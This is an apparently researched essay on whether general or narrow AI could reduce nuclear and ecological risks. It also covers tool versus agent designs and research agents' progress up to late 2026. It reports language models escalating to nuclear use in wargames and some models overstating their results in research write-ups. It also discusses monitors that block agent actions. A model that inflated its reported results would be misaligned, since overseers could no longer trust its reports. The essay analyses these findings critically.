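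The owner might cheat by loading the detectors to match a fake, so the inspector also tests a warhead taken from a deployed missile and randomly chooses which set of detectors goes with which object. A cheating owner has at most a 1 in 2 chance of escaping detection in each round, and less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping it for ten rounds. In 2016 researchers successfully tested the idea on metal cubes. General AI might extend such methods to harder problems, such as showing that a country has no hidden warheads. An AI inspector could also examine secret data, report only whether the country was complying, and then erase its copy of the data. Both governments would have to be sure that nobody had tampered with the AI, and one of them would have to give the AI access to its secret data.

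### Language models in simulated crises

General AI could also make nuclear war more likely, including by giving leaders bad advice. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented nations in a wargame. Most of the models escalated suddenly and unpredictably. Some entered arms races, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons, according to a summary by Jensen and colleagues.

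*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in longer crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time.

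At least one side used a battlefield nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games and threatened all-out nuclear attack in 76 per cent. After one side took a nuclear step, the other backed down only a quarter of the time. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that the game offered eight ways to make concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and that no model used any of them. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and lost all of them to the other models, but it escalated sharply in games with a deadline and won 75 per cent of them.

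The headline numbers need some care because the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, to imitate the confusion of war. This happened at least once in 86 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because this rule overrode a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an online essay, criticises some of the totals for counting these accidents as the models' own behaviour. *When the world's at stake*, a commentary in War on the Rocks, considers Payne's paper more careful than the coverage of it. The games had no human players, so they do not show whether people would have done better under the same rules. In another simulation, of a crisis between the United States and China without nuclear options, models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

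Jensen and colleagues found much more restraint when they tested escalation with single questions. They wrote 76 crisis scenarios and asked eight models to choose between not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. The models chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers, but to threaten their use in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model. They chose a nuclear option three times as often when advising North Korea as when advising the United States, which may partly reflect real differences between the two countries' policies.

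The two results are compatible. A model answering a single question can decline to escalate, whereas a model in Payne's games could be losing turn after turn, which is closer to what a leader in a crisis would face. Jensen and colleagues also found that a model asked the same question about a crisis five times gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. Companies have since released stronger models and could train them to be more cautious. But a government that relied on a model for advice would need to know how it behaved after days of pressure, and researchers have mostly tested short exchanges.

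### AI in command systems and the search for submarines

Seven of the nine nuclear states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Rautenbach, in *Play to prevent*, expects people to keep the final say in the large nuclear states, but warns that AI could still influence their decisions through its advice. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) describes growing opportunities to build AI into nuclear command and communications, and falling barriers to doing so.

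Some governments may want to automate the launch decision itself. The Soviet Union built a system known as the "dead hand", which could help launch a retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that were losing ground. They accept that a machine might decide more rationally than frightened people, but point out that enemies could deceive it and that it might miss things people grasp by intuition. Petrov relied on this kind of intuition in 1983 when he considered what an American attack would plausibly look like.

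A more technical worry is that AI could find the submarines and mobile missiles a country needs to retaliate, by combining faint signals from sonar, satellites and other sensors that no analyst could follow together. An attacker would still have to find almost all of them, because one surviving submarine could carry dozens of warheads. If a country has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has an independent 90 per cent chance of finding each, the chance of finding all ten is only 35 per cent. If the chance of finding each is 99 per cent, the chance of finding all ten rises to 90 per cent.

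The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such efforts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Williams and colleagues found that the median participant would not change their estimate of the risk if submarines became easier to detect. However, governments could act on a mistaken fear. Rendall and colleagues warn that if leaders feared their submarines were no longer safe, they might disperse their weapons, give more officers the authority to launch or fire sooner in a crisis.

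### A race to AGI as a cause of war

A country could also start a war to stop a rival from reaching superintelligence first. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rivals to sabotage any country that tries to dominate through AI, first with spying and cyberattacks on its training runs and then, if necessary, with strikes on its data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" and hope the threat will deter every country from trying, as the threat of retaliation deters nuclear attack.

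Critics, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney in their reply "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work", doubt that the comparison holds. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but governments would have to guess from espionage and electricity use how close a rival was to superintelligence. They might guess wrong or notice too late. A country could also bury its computing or spread it over many sites, so sabotage might only delay the project while giving the country a reason to retaliate.

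Rendall and colleagues are unsure how likely such a war is. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear power over an apparently harmless research programme. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a government that could see its rival's AI improving itself rapidly might take a similar risk. Taiwan also makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, which would matter even more in an AI race. In 2024 the median expert in the study by Williams and colleagues already saw a 25 per cent chance that China would invade Taiwan before 2030, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe.

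A serious risk of using AGI to prevent nuclear war is that fear of losing the race to build it could cause a war first. The benefits would come only after somebody had built it and rivals had learned to trust it. An agreement between the leading countries to develop AGI together or slowly would reduce that danger, but the rivals who would have to negotiate it have not replaced New START.

### Feeding people after a nuclear war

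If prevention fails, most deaths could come from hunger. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it could block sunlight for years and cool the planet. In 2022 an international team of researchers estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people through famine, and a war between India and Pakistan more than 2 billion. These estimates depend on how much soot would rise high enough to stay there. Researchers at Los Alamos simulated a smaller war and found that much less soot would do so, and researchers still disagree.

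People could do a good deal to reduce such a famine. About a third of the world's grain goes to animals, and people could eat much of it instead. Farmers could plant potatoes and other hardy crops closer to the equator and build simple greenhouses. Researchers have also studied foods that need little or no sunlight, such as sugar made from wood in converted paper mills and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. Companies already sell this protein as animal feed. Seaweed would keep growing in tropical seas, and a 2024 study found that seaweed farms could expand within 9 to 14 months to supply the equivalent of 45 per cent of the world's food needs. People could eat only part of the seaweed directly because it contains too much iodine, so the rest would go to animals and fuel.

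None of these methods needs general AI. Narrow crop models can already estimate what would grow where under a darker sky, and the uncertain parts, such as how fast a paper mill could switch to making sugar, need trials in real factories. A general system could help adapt the plans to thousands of places, and the models of late 2026 could already do much of that work. Planning should happen before a war, because the electricity, data centres and communications that such a system needs might be gone afterwards.

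Trade would be a harder problem than technology. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, about twenty countries restricted food exports even though the world had enough to eat. In a nuclear winter, countries with food to spare would be under far more pressure to keep it. An AI could work out where the grain would save the most lives, but it could not make those countries send it.

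## Ecological collapse

Ecological collapse would threaten the food supply more slowly than a nuclear war, which could ruin harvests within months. An ecosystem has collapsed when it has lost its defining features and does not regain them for decades, even if the pressure on it eases. The cod fishery off Newfoundland is an example. Canadian scientists overestimated the stock for years, and when they corrected their figures in 1989, their advice implied a catch of about 125,000 tonnes. The government allowed 235,000. By 1992 cod were so scarce that the government closed the fishery, and about 30,000 people lost their jobs. The moratorium lasted until 2024.

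Regional collapses like this one have happened many times. Scientists disagree about whether enough of them could add up to a global catastrophe.

### From regional losses to a global catastrophe

In 2009 a group led by the Swedish scientist Johan Rockström proposed a set of planetary boundaries, which is the best-known attempt to measure the global danger. The group chose nine processes that keep the planet stable, such as the climate, the flow of fresh water and the variety of life, and set limits for them. The limit for extinctions is 10 per million species each year, and scientists put the current rate above 100.

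People have now crossed seven of the nine planetary boundaries, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check* (2026). Climate change, biodiversity loss, fertiliser pollution and synthetic substances such as plastics are in the high-risk zone (Sangomla, *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*, 2026). Land use, fresh water and ocean acidity are in a zone of increasing risk. Only the ozone layer and fine-particle air pollution have improved over the past decade.

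Rockström's group sets each planetary boundary at the cautious end of a range of uncertainty, so crossing one does not necessarily mean that a system will collapse. Nor does the group claim that every process has a global tipping point. Critics think the framework still suggests otherwise. In 2013 Barry Brook, Erle Ellis and colleagues argued that ecosystems on land respond mainly to local pressures and connect only weakly across continents, so they are unlikely to reach a tipping point together. In 2018 José Montoya, Ian Donohue and Stuart Pimm argued that no evidence supports a global threshold for biodiversity, and that setting one might encourage governments to treat losses below it as harmless.

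The critics seem right about forests and species, where harm builds up place by place, but their case is weaker where one cause acts everywhere at once. For example, heat strong enough to bleach coral affected about 84.4 per cent of the world's reef area between January 2023 and September 2025, according to We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (2026).

Shared causes matter most for food. If ten large farming regions each have a 5 per cent chance of a failed harvest in any year, and the failures are independent, three or more fail together in about 1 per cent of years. Suppose instead that a worldwide drought comes one year in ten and raises every region's chance to 25 per cent, while the chance in other years is low enough to keep each region's average at 5 per cent. Three or more then fail together in about 5 per cent of years.

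Most single ecological losses would be smaller than that. Animal pollination accounts directly for only 5 to 8 per cent of the world's crop output, because wheat, rice and maize don't need insects. Losing all pollinators would cause widespread vitamin shortages and poor harvests of fruit and nuts, but would not by itself cause global famine. A global catastrophe would probably require several losses together, made worse by governments that stopped exporting food. That looks unlikely this century, and extinction much less likely still, but severe regional harm is close to certain.

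### Why the losses continue

IPBES, an intergovernmental body that reviews research on nature, reported in 2019 that about a million species face extinction. It ranked the direct causes, from largest to smallest, as changes in the use of land and sea, overfishing and hunting, climate change, pollution, and invasive species. In 2023 it estimated that invasive species cost the world more than $423 billion a year and had contributed to 60 per cent of recorded extinctions.

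People mostly know how to reduce these pressures, by clearing less forest, catching fewer fish, using fertiliser more carefully and inspecting cargo for stowaway animals. One exception is a fungus that infects the skin of amphibians. It has contributed to the decline of about 500 species, and nobody knows how to remove it from the wild. AI that helped to find a treatment would provide knowledge that people lack.

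Money is a much more common obstacle. IPBES estimated in February 2026 that $7.3 trillion of public and private finance directly harmed nature in 2023, including about $2.4 trillion in public subsidies. Conservation and restoration received $220 billion, about 3% as much. Many of the subsidies make fuel, fertiliser or water cheaper for people who would campaign hard to keep them, while the damage is spread thinly across everyone else.

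In 2022 governments set 23 targets for 2030 under the UN biodiversity convention. They agreed to raise $200 billion a year for nature and to cut harmful subsidies by at least $500 billion a year. In October 2026, after a review found them off track, they adopted a plan in Yerevan to speed up progress. Astrid Schomaker, who runs the convention's secretariat, said "we know what needs to change" (Convention on Biological Diversity, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature*, 2026). AsiaOne's *Countries reach COP17 deal to speed up biodiversity action* (2026) reported that funding remained hard to secure, and Eco-Business' *COP17* found few concrete steps against the causes of biodiversity loss.

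Such agreements can be slow to reach, as with fishing subsidies. Members of the World Trade Organization began negotiating limits in 2001, agreed in 2022 to stop subsidising illegal fishing and the fishing of depleted stocks, and brought the deal into force in September 2025. They have still not agreed to limit the larger subsidies that pay for too many boats.

### Brazil's satellite alerts

Brazil offers unusually good evidence about what better information can do, because its government has monitored the Amazon with the same kind of satellite system under presidents with very different goals. In 2004 INPE, the national space research institute, began running DETER, which compares recent satellite images and alerts the environmental police to new clearings. The table shows the area cleared in the year ending each July.

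| Year | Enforcement | Forest cleared (km²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Alerts just beginning | about 27,800 |
| 2012 | Alerts guide inspectors | about 4,600 |
| 2019 to 2022 | Weakened | more than 10,000 a year |
| 2023 | Returning | about 9,000 |
| 2026 | Restored | about 3,300 |

Clearing had crept up after 2012, but it rose much faster once Jair Bolsonaro took office in January 2019. His administration weakened the enforcement agencies and loosened regulations (Sá Pessoa, 2026, *Environmentalists celebrate Lula's reelection in Brazil*). The satellites kept working, but Bolsonaro attacked the results, and INPE's director, Ricardo Galvão, lost his job in August 2019 after defending them (Pivetta, 2024, *Forest Guardians*). President Lula restored enforcement in 2023. The 2026 figure for clearing is the lowest since records began in 1988. Clearing also reached a record low in the Cerrado, the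 neighbouring savanna (Ritchie, 2026, *Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon falls to its lowest year on record*), so loggers and ranchers do not seem to have simply moved there. The figures leave out much of the forest that fire and logging have damaged but left standing.

This sequence alone does not prove that enforcement reduced clearing. Soya traders agreed in 2006 not to buy from newly cleared land, the government created new reserves, and crop prices rose and fell. Inspectors also go where clearing is worst, so a simple comparison can make enforcement look useless or even harmful.

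In *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon* (2023), Assunção, Gandour and Rocha used cloud cover to isolate the effect of enforcement on deforestation. DETER cannot detect clearing through clouds, so a municipality gets fewer alerts and fewer visits from inspectors in a cloudy year, regardless of how much forest people there want to clear. The economists followed 521 municipalities from 2006 to 2016, measuring enforcement by fines and controlling for rainfall, temperature and crop prices. Cloudier municipalities received fewer fines and lost more forest the next year. Before DETER existed, clouds mostly made no difference to the next year's clearing, which supports the idea that they affected deforestation only by hiding it from the system.

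"DETERring Deforestation in the Amazon" estimates that raising enforcement by half cuts clearing by about 25 per cent, though the standard error implies a plausible range of about 2 to 48 per cent. The paper also simulates weaker policies between 2007 and 2016, when people cleared 69,500 km². The simulated total is 279,000 km² with fines at their level before DETER, Brazil's satellite alert system, and 338,000 km² with no enforcement. These totals extrapolate far beyond the changes in enforcement that clouds caused by blocking the satellites' view, so they are much less certain than the direction of the effect.

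Speed mattered because Brazilian law lets inspectors seize or destroy the tractors of people they catch clearing forest illegally, which hurts far more than a fine. Inspectors who arrive a month later often find an empty field and nobody to charge. The economists estimate that the effort cost only 69 cents for each tonne of carbon dioxide it kept out of the air, even counting the entire budgets of INPE and the environmental police.

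### How much of the alert system is AI

Very little of this was AI. Pivetta describes ten technicians in Belém who examined the images on screen and marked the clearings by hand. *Configuration Assessment of Deter-RT* (Reis, Doblas and colleagues, 2025) reports that every DETER system in operation as of August 2025 still relied on people reading images. One automatic radar system ran from 2021 to 2024. It flagged places where the radar echo fell more than a set amount below its usual level, a method closer to ordinary statistics than to machine learning. INPE stopped it because it depended on a Google platform, and is developing a successor.

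INPE has since begun to automate more of the work. In September 2025 it presented a new daily monitoring system for the Amazon that uses machine learning (Agência Brasil, 2025). In a separate experiment, researchers trained a neural network on past maps and found that people would need to check only 3 per cent of the target area by eye. That would save time, but the cost of ten salaries was not what held Brazil back.

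Radar is more promising because it works through cloud. Clouds hide much of the Amazon from November to April, and the Brazilian study implies that people clear more forest where clouds block the satellites' view. A narrow program that reliably read radar images would close that gap. More general models could help with paperwork. Offenders have long left many Brazilian environmental fines unpaid during long appeals, and a language model could assemble land records, images and legal arguments for prosecutors. A shortage of labour limits this work, and the models of late 2026 could already ease it.

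Neither kind of AI could have replaced the decision to enforce the law. In October 2026 Lula won re-election with 51.8 per cent of the vote against Bolsonaro's son Flávio, who had promised policies like his father's. Donors to a new fund that pays countries to keep their forests had waited for the result. The day after the vote the Netherlands pledged $500 million, bringing the fund to $7.8 billion of its year-end target of $10 billion.

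### Counting animals, ships and fields

AI already does a growing share of wildlife monitoring. Ecologists' automatic cameras produce millions of photographs, most of which nobody has time to examine. In 2018 a team led by Mohammad Sadegh Norouzzadeh trained a program on 3.2 million pictures from the Serengeti. The program was as accurate as human volunteers (96.6 per cent) on 99.3 per cent of the images, which would save more than 17,000 hours of work. BirdNET, a program from Cornell University and Chemnitz University of Technology, recognises more than 6,000 species by their sounds, most of them birds.

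Species-recognition programs show which species are present, and sometimes whether they are becoming rarer, but are worse at explaining why. Their accuracy also drops in places unlike those where researchers collected the training data, which come disproportionately from rich countries. Scientists have not described the great majority of insect and fungus species, so someone must collect labelled examples before a program can learn to recognise them.

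At sea, the main gap in monitoring was ships that do not broadcast their position. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Fernando Paolo, David Kroodsma and colleagues trained programs to find vessels in satellite images from 2017 to 2021, then compared the results with public tracking signals. About three-quarters of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in the tracking data. Many of these were fishing legally, since not every country requires small industrial boats to broadcast.

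Two studies in *Science* in 2025 then used such images to check marine reserves. One found industrial fishing vessels, most of them untracked, in nearly half of the coastal reserves it examined. The other looked only at reserves that ban industrial fishing and found hardly any there. Together, the studies suggest that the strictness of the rules matters a great deal. Researchers could not have tested that across the world's oceans before these programs existed.

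AI has also improved land mapping. In 2025 Google DeepMind released AlphaEarth Foundations, which combines many kinds of satellite data into a compact description of each 10-metre square of land. In its developers' tests, it made 24 per cent fewer errors on average than the other methods they tried. It also needs few labelled examples, which helps countries with small mapping agencies.

Whether such data change decisions depends on who receives them. Fanny Moffette and colleagues studied free deforestation alerts in 22 tropical countries. They reported in 2021 that the chance of deforestation fell by 18 per cent in Africa where people had subscribed to the alerts, but they found no clear effect in South America or Asia. In a randomised trial in the Peruvian Amazon, Tara Slough and colleagues gave indigenous communities satellite alerts and trained and paid local people to patrol. These communities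 lost about half as much forest as comparable ones in the first year, and about a fifth less in the second. Because the patrollers were also paid and had a right to defend the land, the trial did not isolate the effect of the alerts. But alerts seem to do little when there is nobody to act on them.

### Farming on less land

More capable AI would help most by making it less worthwhile to clear land. Farming occupies nearly half of the world's habitable land. Livestock and the fields that grow their feed take up about four-fifths of that farmland but supply less than a fifth of people's calories.

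Raising yields is one way to reduce the land needed for farming. Maize farmers in much of Africa harvest around 2 tonnes per hectare, compared with about 11 in the United States. Most of that gap comes from a lack of fertiliser, irrigation, roads and credit, so better seed would close only part of it. AI might help more where yields are already high, by redesigning how crops use light, which breeders have barely improved. A general system that could connect genetics, chemistry and field trials would help with this work, though each trial would still take a growing season.

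Higher yields would spare less land than they could, because cheaper food would lead people to eat more. If yields doubled and people ate 30 per cent more, farmers would need 65 per cent of the land they used before, not half. Near a forest, higher yields can even lead to more clearing. A farmer who can earn twice as much from each hectare has more reason to clear another, particularly if the crop goes to a world market so large that the extra supply hardly lowers the price. Higher yields therefore reliably spare forest only where governments also protect it.

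Substitutes for meat could do more, because they would reduce demand for farmland. Joseph Poore and Thomas Nemecek calculated in 2018 that a world without animal products would need about three-quarters less farmland. In 2022 a team led by Florian Humpenöder estimated that replacing a fifth of the world's beef and lamb with protein from microbes by 2050 would cut annual deforestation to about half what it would otherwise be. In the Brazilian Amazon, pasture covers 63 per cent of cleared land and crops only 6 per cent, according to Assunção and colleagues, so cheaper beef substitutes would reduce demand for the main use of cleared forest.

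Cheap substitutes for beef are the best argument for powerful AI in this area, because they could protect forests much as cheap substitutes for CFCs protected the ozone layer. If a substitute tasted as good as beef and cost half as much, shoppers would switch without a treaty. The obstacles include the cost of growing cells or microbes in large tanks, the texture of the product and the price of the nutrients. AI could speed up work on these engineering problems. Specialised programs can already design proteins and tune a fermentation tank. A general system might reach a good product years earlier by working on all of these problems together, which would save a large area of forest.

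Meat has more defenders than CFCs had. Italy banned the sale of meat grown from cells in 2023, and Florida and Alabama followed in 2024, before any company was selling it widely. Hundreds of millions of people keep animals for a living, and some have few other ways to store wealth. If cell-grown meat became much cheaper, such bans would be harder to maintain, but ranchers would also have more reason to ask for them.

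### Predicting a collapse

AI might also warn people before an ecosystem collapses. An ecosystem recovers more slowly from shocks such as droughts when it is close to a tipping point. In the simplest model, the disturbance in one year is *a* times the disturbance the year before, plus random weather. Half of a shock is gone after one year if *a* is 0.5, but this takes between six and seven years if *a* is 0.9. The system also swings more widely, because its variance is proportional to 1/(1 − *a*²), which is about four times as large at 0.9 as at 0.5. Scientists can look for both signs in long records.

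In 2022 Chris Boulton, Timothy Lenton and Niklas Boers found from satellite data that more than three-quarters of the Amazon had been recovering more slowly from disturbances since the early 2000s. Others have trained neural networks on simulated collapses to recognise the signs of an approaching collapse earlier. Both methods are narrow and can fail. Some collapses follow a sudden shock, with no gradual approach to the threshold, and slower recovery does not show how far away the threshold is.

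A far more capable system might build a model of a whole forest or sea, including its species, soils, weather and people. It would still have few examples to learn from, because scientists have watched few large ecosystems collapse from beginning to end with good instruments. Amodei lists missing data and inherent complexity among the limits on even very capable AI, and both apply here. A general system might be most useful for deciding which measurements to take and running the robots that take them.

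A reliable forecast would matter most to governments that were already willing to act. Canada's ministers had a fairly clear warning about the cod in 1989, but they allowed a larger catch to protect jobs for the time being. A more precise warning might have persuaded them to act, since doubt about the earlier figures made delay easier to defend, but it would not have replaced the income fishing crews would lose by staying in port.

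### What would remain

If farmers doubled their yields, beef substitutes became cheap, and ecologists could forecast collapses well, the pressure on forests would fall a great deal and wildlife would benefit enormously. Warming, which other measures have to stop, would still endanger reefs. Invasive species would continue to arrive on ships, probably in greater numbers if the world grew richer faster. Mines, roads and cities would still need land.

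In parts of the Amazon, people also clear public forest to claim the land, and some of them hold it to sell later. Cheaper food would lower the land's price but not entirely remove the motive for clearing it. Brazil could remove much of that motive by legally protecting the roughly 700,000 km² of public forest that it has not yet assigned to any use. This would require no new technology, but it would require support in Congress, where one coalition of environmental groups counts seven in ten incoming members as opponents of the environmental agenda.

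## Whether narrow tools can do the work without general agents

Specialised programs can now forecast storms, predict protein shapes and find fishing boats that don't broadcast their position. People decide what each program should look for and what to do with the results. Supporters of narrow tools think people can keep making these decisions, while supporters of AGI expect this to become the slowest part of the work and think a system that chooses its own next step would achieve far more.

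Breadth and independence remain separate matters, and evidence that research needs general ability is not evidence that it needs autonomous AI.

### The argument that agents beat tools

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps to explain what a tool AI would be. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky thought a far more capable AI could work the same way, calculating which action would best achieve a goal and describing it without carrying it out.

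The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people who use agents will outcompete people who use tools. One reason is speed, because human review becomes the slowest step once an AI does everything else. If review takes a tenth of a study's original time, the study can run at most ten times as fast while a person still reviews it. Branwen also points to chess, where for some years a person working with a program had the advantage over a program alone. From about 2007, these teams increasingly lost because of the human partner's mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

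His other reason is that agents learn better, because they can choose their own data, computations and actions. Suppose a chemist wants to find the temperature at which a battery material fails, to within a thousandth of the possible range. Testing at evenly spaced temperatures would take about 1,000 samples. A program that picks each temperature after seeing the previous result can halve the remaining range with each test, so it needs ten. Branwen finds the same advantage throughout AI, in programs that decide which examples to learn from, how long to work on a hard problem or when to consult a database. AlphaGo reached professional level by studying human games and became superhuman by playing against itself. An agent can also choose to only answer questions, so in principle the best agent is at least as good as the best tool.

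The economic part of this argument has held up well. Companies now sell agents, and If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* says this is because users want them and building them makes business sense. The part about learning is weaker than it seems. The chemist's program chooses its own experiments, but only from a list of temperatures. AlphaGo chose its own moves, yet Aguirre counts it among the mildest tools. Choosing data inside a laboratory or a game is very different from being free to spend money or log in to other computers. Language models also gained much of their ability by predicting existing text, without choosing their data.

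*Tools want to become agents* describes another way a tool could turn into an agent. Someone might ask a very capable tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available. The AI is one of those resources, perhaps the most powerful, so the best plan may be to put it in charge. A person would still have to accept the plan, and a program that only predicts protein shapes could not propose it. But a general planner might propose it, and a government losing a war or failing to contain an epidemic might accept.

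### Designs that keep people in charge

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that people could have the abilities of AGI without building an independent agent. He proposed "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each do a bounded job, such as translating a document or designing a machine part. Some of these services would develop new ones. If a vaccine laboratory needed a program that did not exist, they would gather the data, then train and test the program under human direction. Drexler thought the collection could eventually do anything an AGI could, although no part of it would need broad goals of its own.

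Drexler's example of self-driving cars answers some of Branwen's argument about learning. A manufacturer can pool the experience of *N* cars, which gathers data *N* times as fast as one car would, train new software centrally, and test the update before sending it out. A machine can therefore benefit from experience without changing itself while it works.

Drexler also warns that such services could help criminals, or build a dangerous agent for anyone who asked for one. He adds that several services working together might start to behave like an agent that nobody had designed.

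This is a better argument against autonomy than against generality, since Drexler's collection would cover every task, including AI research. He also expected broad ability to come from combining many specialised parts, but companies got much of it from single language models that translate, write code and answer medical questions. They usually surround those models with separate tools and checks, as he expected.

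Aguirre's composite systems resemble Drexler's services, except that no component may come close to AGI. Keep the Future Human concedes that they might take more engineering than one enormous network, but argues that a cap on computing power would make these more transparent systems the more practical choice. If part of a system acts by itself, Aguirre wants its makers to state its probability of failure and justify that figure, as engineers do in other safety-critical fields. One possible justification is a mathematical proof that the program has a certain property, such as that people can always shut it down. Programmers can currently prove this only for short programs and simple properties. AI's recent progress in mathematics makes the idea more realistic than when Aguirre proposed it, though someone still has to state the property correctly.

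Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, is an example of a composite system. Language models propose changes to a computer program, ordinary software runs each version and scores it by a rule that people wrote, and the best versions go into the next round. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, from 1969. But the language models that propose the changes are general models, so a cap strict enough to rule them out would also rule out AlphaEvolve.

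Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI" goes further, because it is meant to have no goals in the world. Bengio and colleagues describe its two parts in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One produces theories to explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. Both attach uncertainty estimates to their outputs. To predict whether a drug will work, for example, the system would average over the plausible explanations and give a probability. It would be general and possibly very capable, but not autonomous, so it would be a tool in Aguirre's sense.

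Bengio and colleagues hope that scientists will use the Scientist AI to plan research, and that companies will use it as a guard on agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm and block the action if the chance was too high. The limit would have to be extremely low. Even a limit of one in a million could let through as many as ten harmful actions a day if a company's agents took ten million actions a day.

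In June 2025 Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to build such a system, with about $30 million from donors. Simpler safeguards already exist. METR's *Notes* describe a monitor that checks each action of an agent under test and can block it, and discuss the evidence that it works and the remaining gaps.

The main difficulty is that a person could easily turn a question-answering system into an agent by writing a short program that asks which action would best achieve some goal, carries out the answer and asks again. Aguirre accepts the general point, writing that pushing one of autonomy, generality and capability very hard tends to raise the others. He suggests training systems that plan poorly or avoid questions about what to do, but either would make them less useful for planning a vaccine campaign. A Scientist AI would therefore protect people from an AI with its own goals only while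 its owners controlled who could use it.

### How far research agents had got by late 2026

Companies mostly test research agents on software and AI research, so there is little evidence of how well they work in other sciences. The results on software are impressive. Kinniment and colleagues found that METR's time horizon, the length of task that models complete half the time, was doubling about every 3.6 months. It had reached 27 hours for public models, up from about an hour in March 2025.

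The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than the exact figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that allowing for uncertainty in human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. However, a systematic error in the completion times could make a given horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

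Agents do less well on the work that researchers actually give them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. In November, OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23 per cent in March, and 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The estimated success rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

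Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such internal figures with benchmark trends. Naam calculates that, at an 80 per cent success rate, the trends imply agents can complete tasks 33 times longer than OpenAI observed and 41 times longer than Google observed. Part of the gap may come from employees giving agents vaguer or harder work, and people disagree about how to interpret the gap. METR found a similar gap in March 2026. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes by recent agents that passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests.

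Even imperfect agents can speed up a laboratory. METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration came from AI. This is significant evidence that general agents help with research, at least in a field that is largely writing and running code.

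Agents have done much worse when they had to find a new idea. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), a study by the research group Epoch AI, Owen asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, with thousands of dollars to spend on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

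These failures may not last. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests of AI systems useful, but Newsroom America reports that models such as Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" at designing them, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

### Where a computer can check the answer

Mathematics might look like a counterexample, since it depends so heavily on new ideas. AI has settled the invariant subspace problem, and in November 2026 the start-up Physical Superintelligence used an AI system to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers. The system found the argument on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026).

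Mathematics differs from most research because software can check a proof line by line, and a wrong attempt wastes only computing time. Suppose a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt. After 5,000 attempts, it has about a 99 per cent chance (1 − 0.999^5000) of at least one success, and the checker will identify any valid proof. Developers can also use the checker in training by rewarding the model whenever a proof passes. Newsroom America notes that this method has driven the gains in coding and mathematics and is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

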